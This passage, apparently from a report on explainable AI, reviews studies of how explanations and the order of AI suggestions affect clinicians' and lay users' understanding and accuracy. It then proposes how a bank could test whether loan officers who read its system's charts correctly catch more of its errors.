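The order in which the page shows information may matter too. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion. When doctors saw the AI's suggestion first, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose most with written explanations, by 19 points. But final accuracy was about the same in either order, so the recommendation is based more on concern about rare mistakes than on better overall results. Following it takes little extra work where officers already read the whole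 application, and it gives the bank a record of what they thought before the system influenced them.

### Comprehension and decisions in the same people

A few studies have measured both how well people understood a system and how well they performed with it, and their results differ. In Kuhl and colleagues' Alien Zoo study, counterfactuals improved both understanding and performance. In Röber and colleagues' house-price experiment, ranges slightly improved people's estimates but not their ability to predict the model's output, so people seem to have made better decisions without learning how the model worked.

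Kruschel and colleagues' experiment on bicycle rentals also measured both comprehension and predictions, but its two groups did equally well on each, so it doesn't show whether better comprehension would have improved the predictions. None of the three studies tested practitioners on decisions from their own jobs.

Studies of clinicians often measure either their understanding of explanations or their decisions, but not both. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) assessed whether 30 doctors, nurses and other clinicians could understand SHAP values and how useful they found them. Fredriksdotter and colleagues measured decisions, confidence and satisfaction. To connect the two, researchers need to know whether clinicians who read an explanation correctly are more likely to catch the system's mistakes.

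The bank could find out by adding a second part to its comprehension test. After the ten questions, each officer would decide 20 invented applications, and the system would be wrong about six of them. The bank could then compare how many errors officers caught depending on whether they knew that the income bar doesn't show what would happen at an average income. It should also count how often each group overrode the system when it was right, since an officer who rejects every recommendation will catch all six errors. Experience could account for any difference, because senior officers may both read charts better and know more about lending. To rule that out, the bank would have to teach a random half of the officers to read the chart before deciding the cases, and see whether that half catches more errors than the rest.
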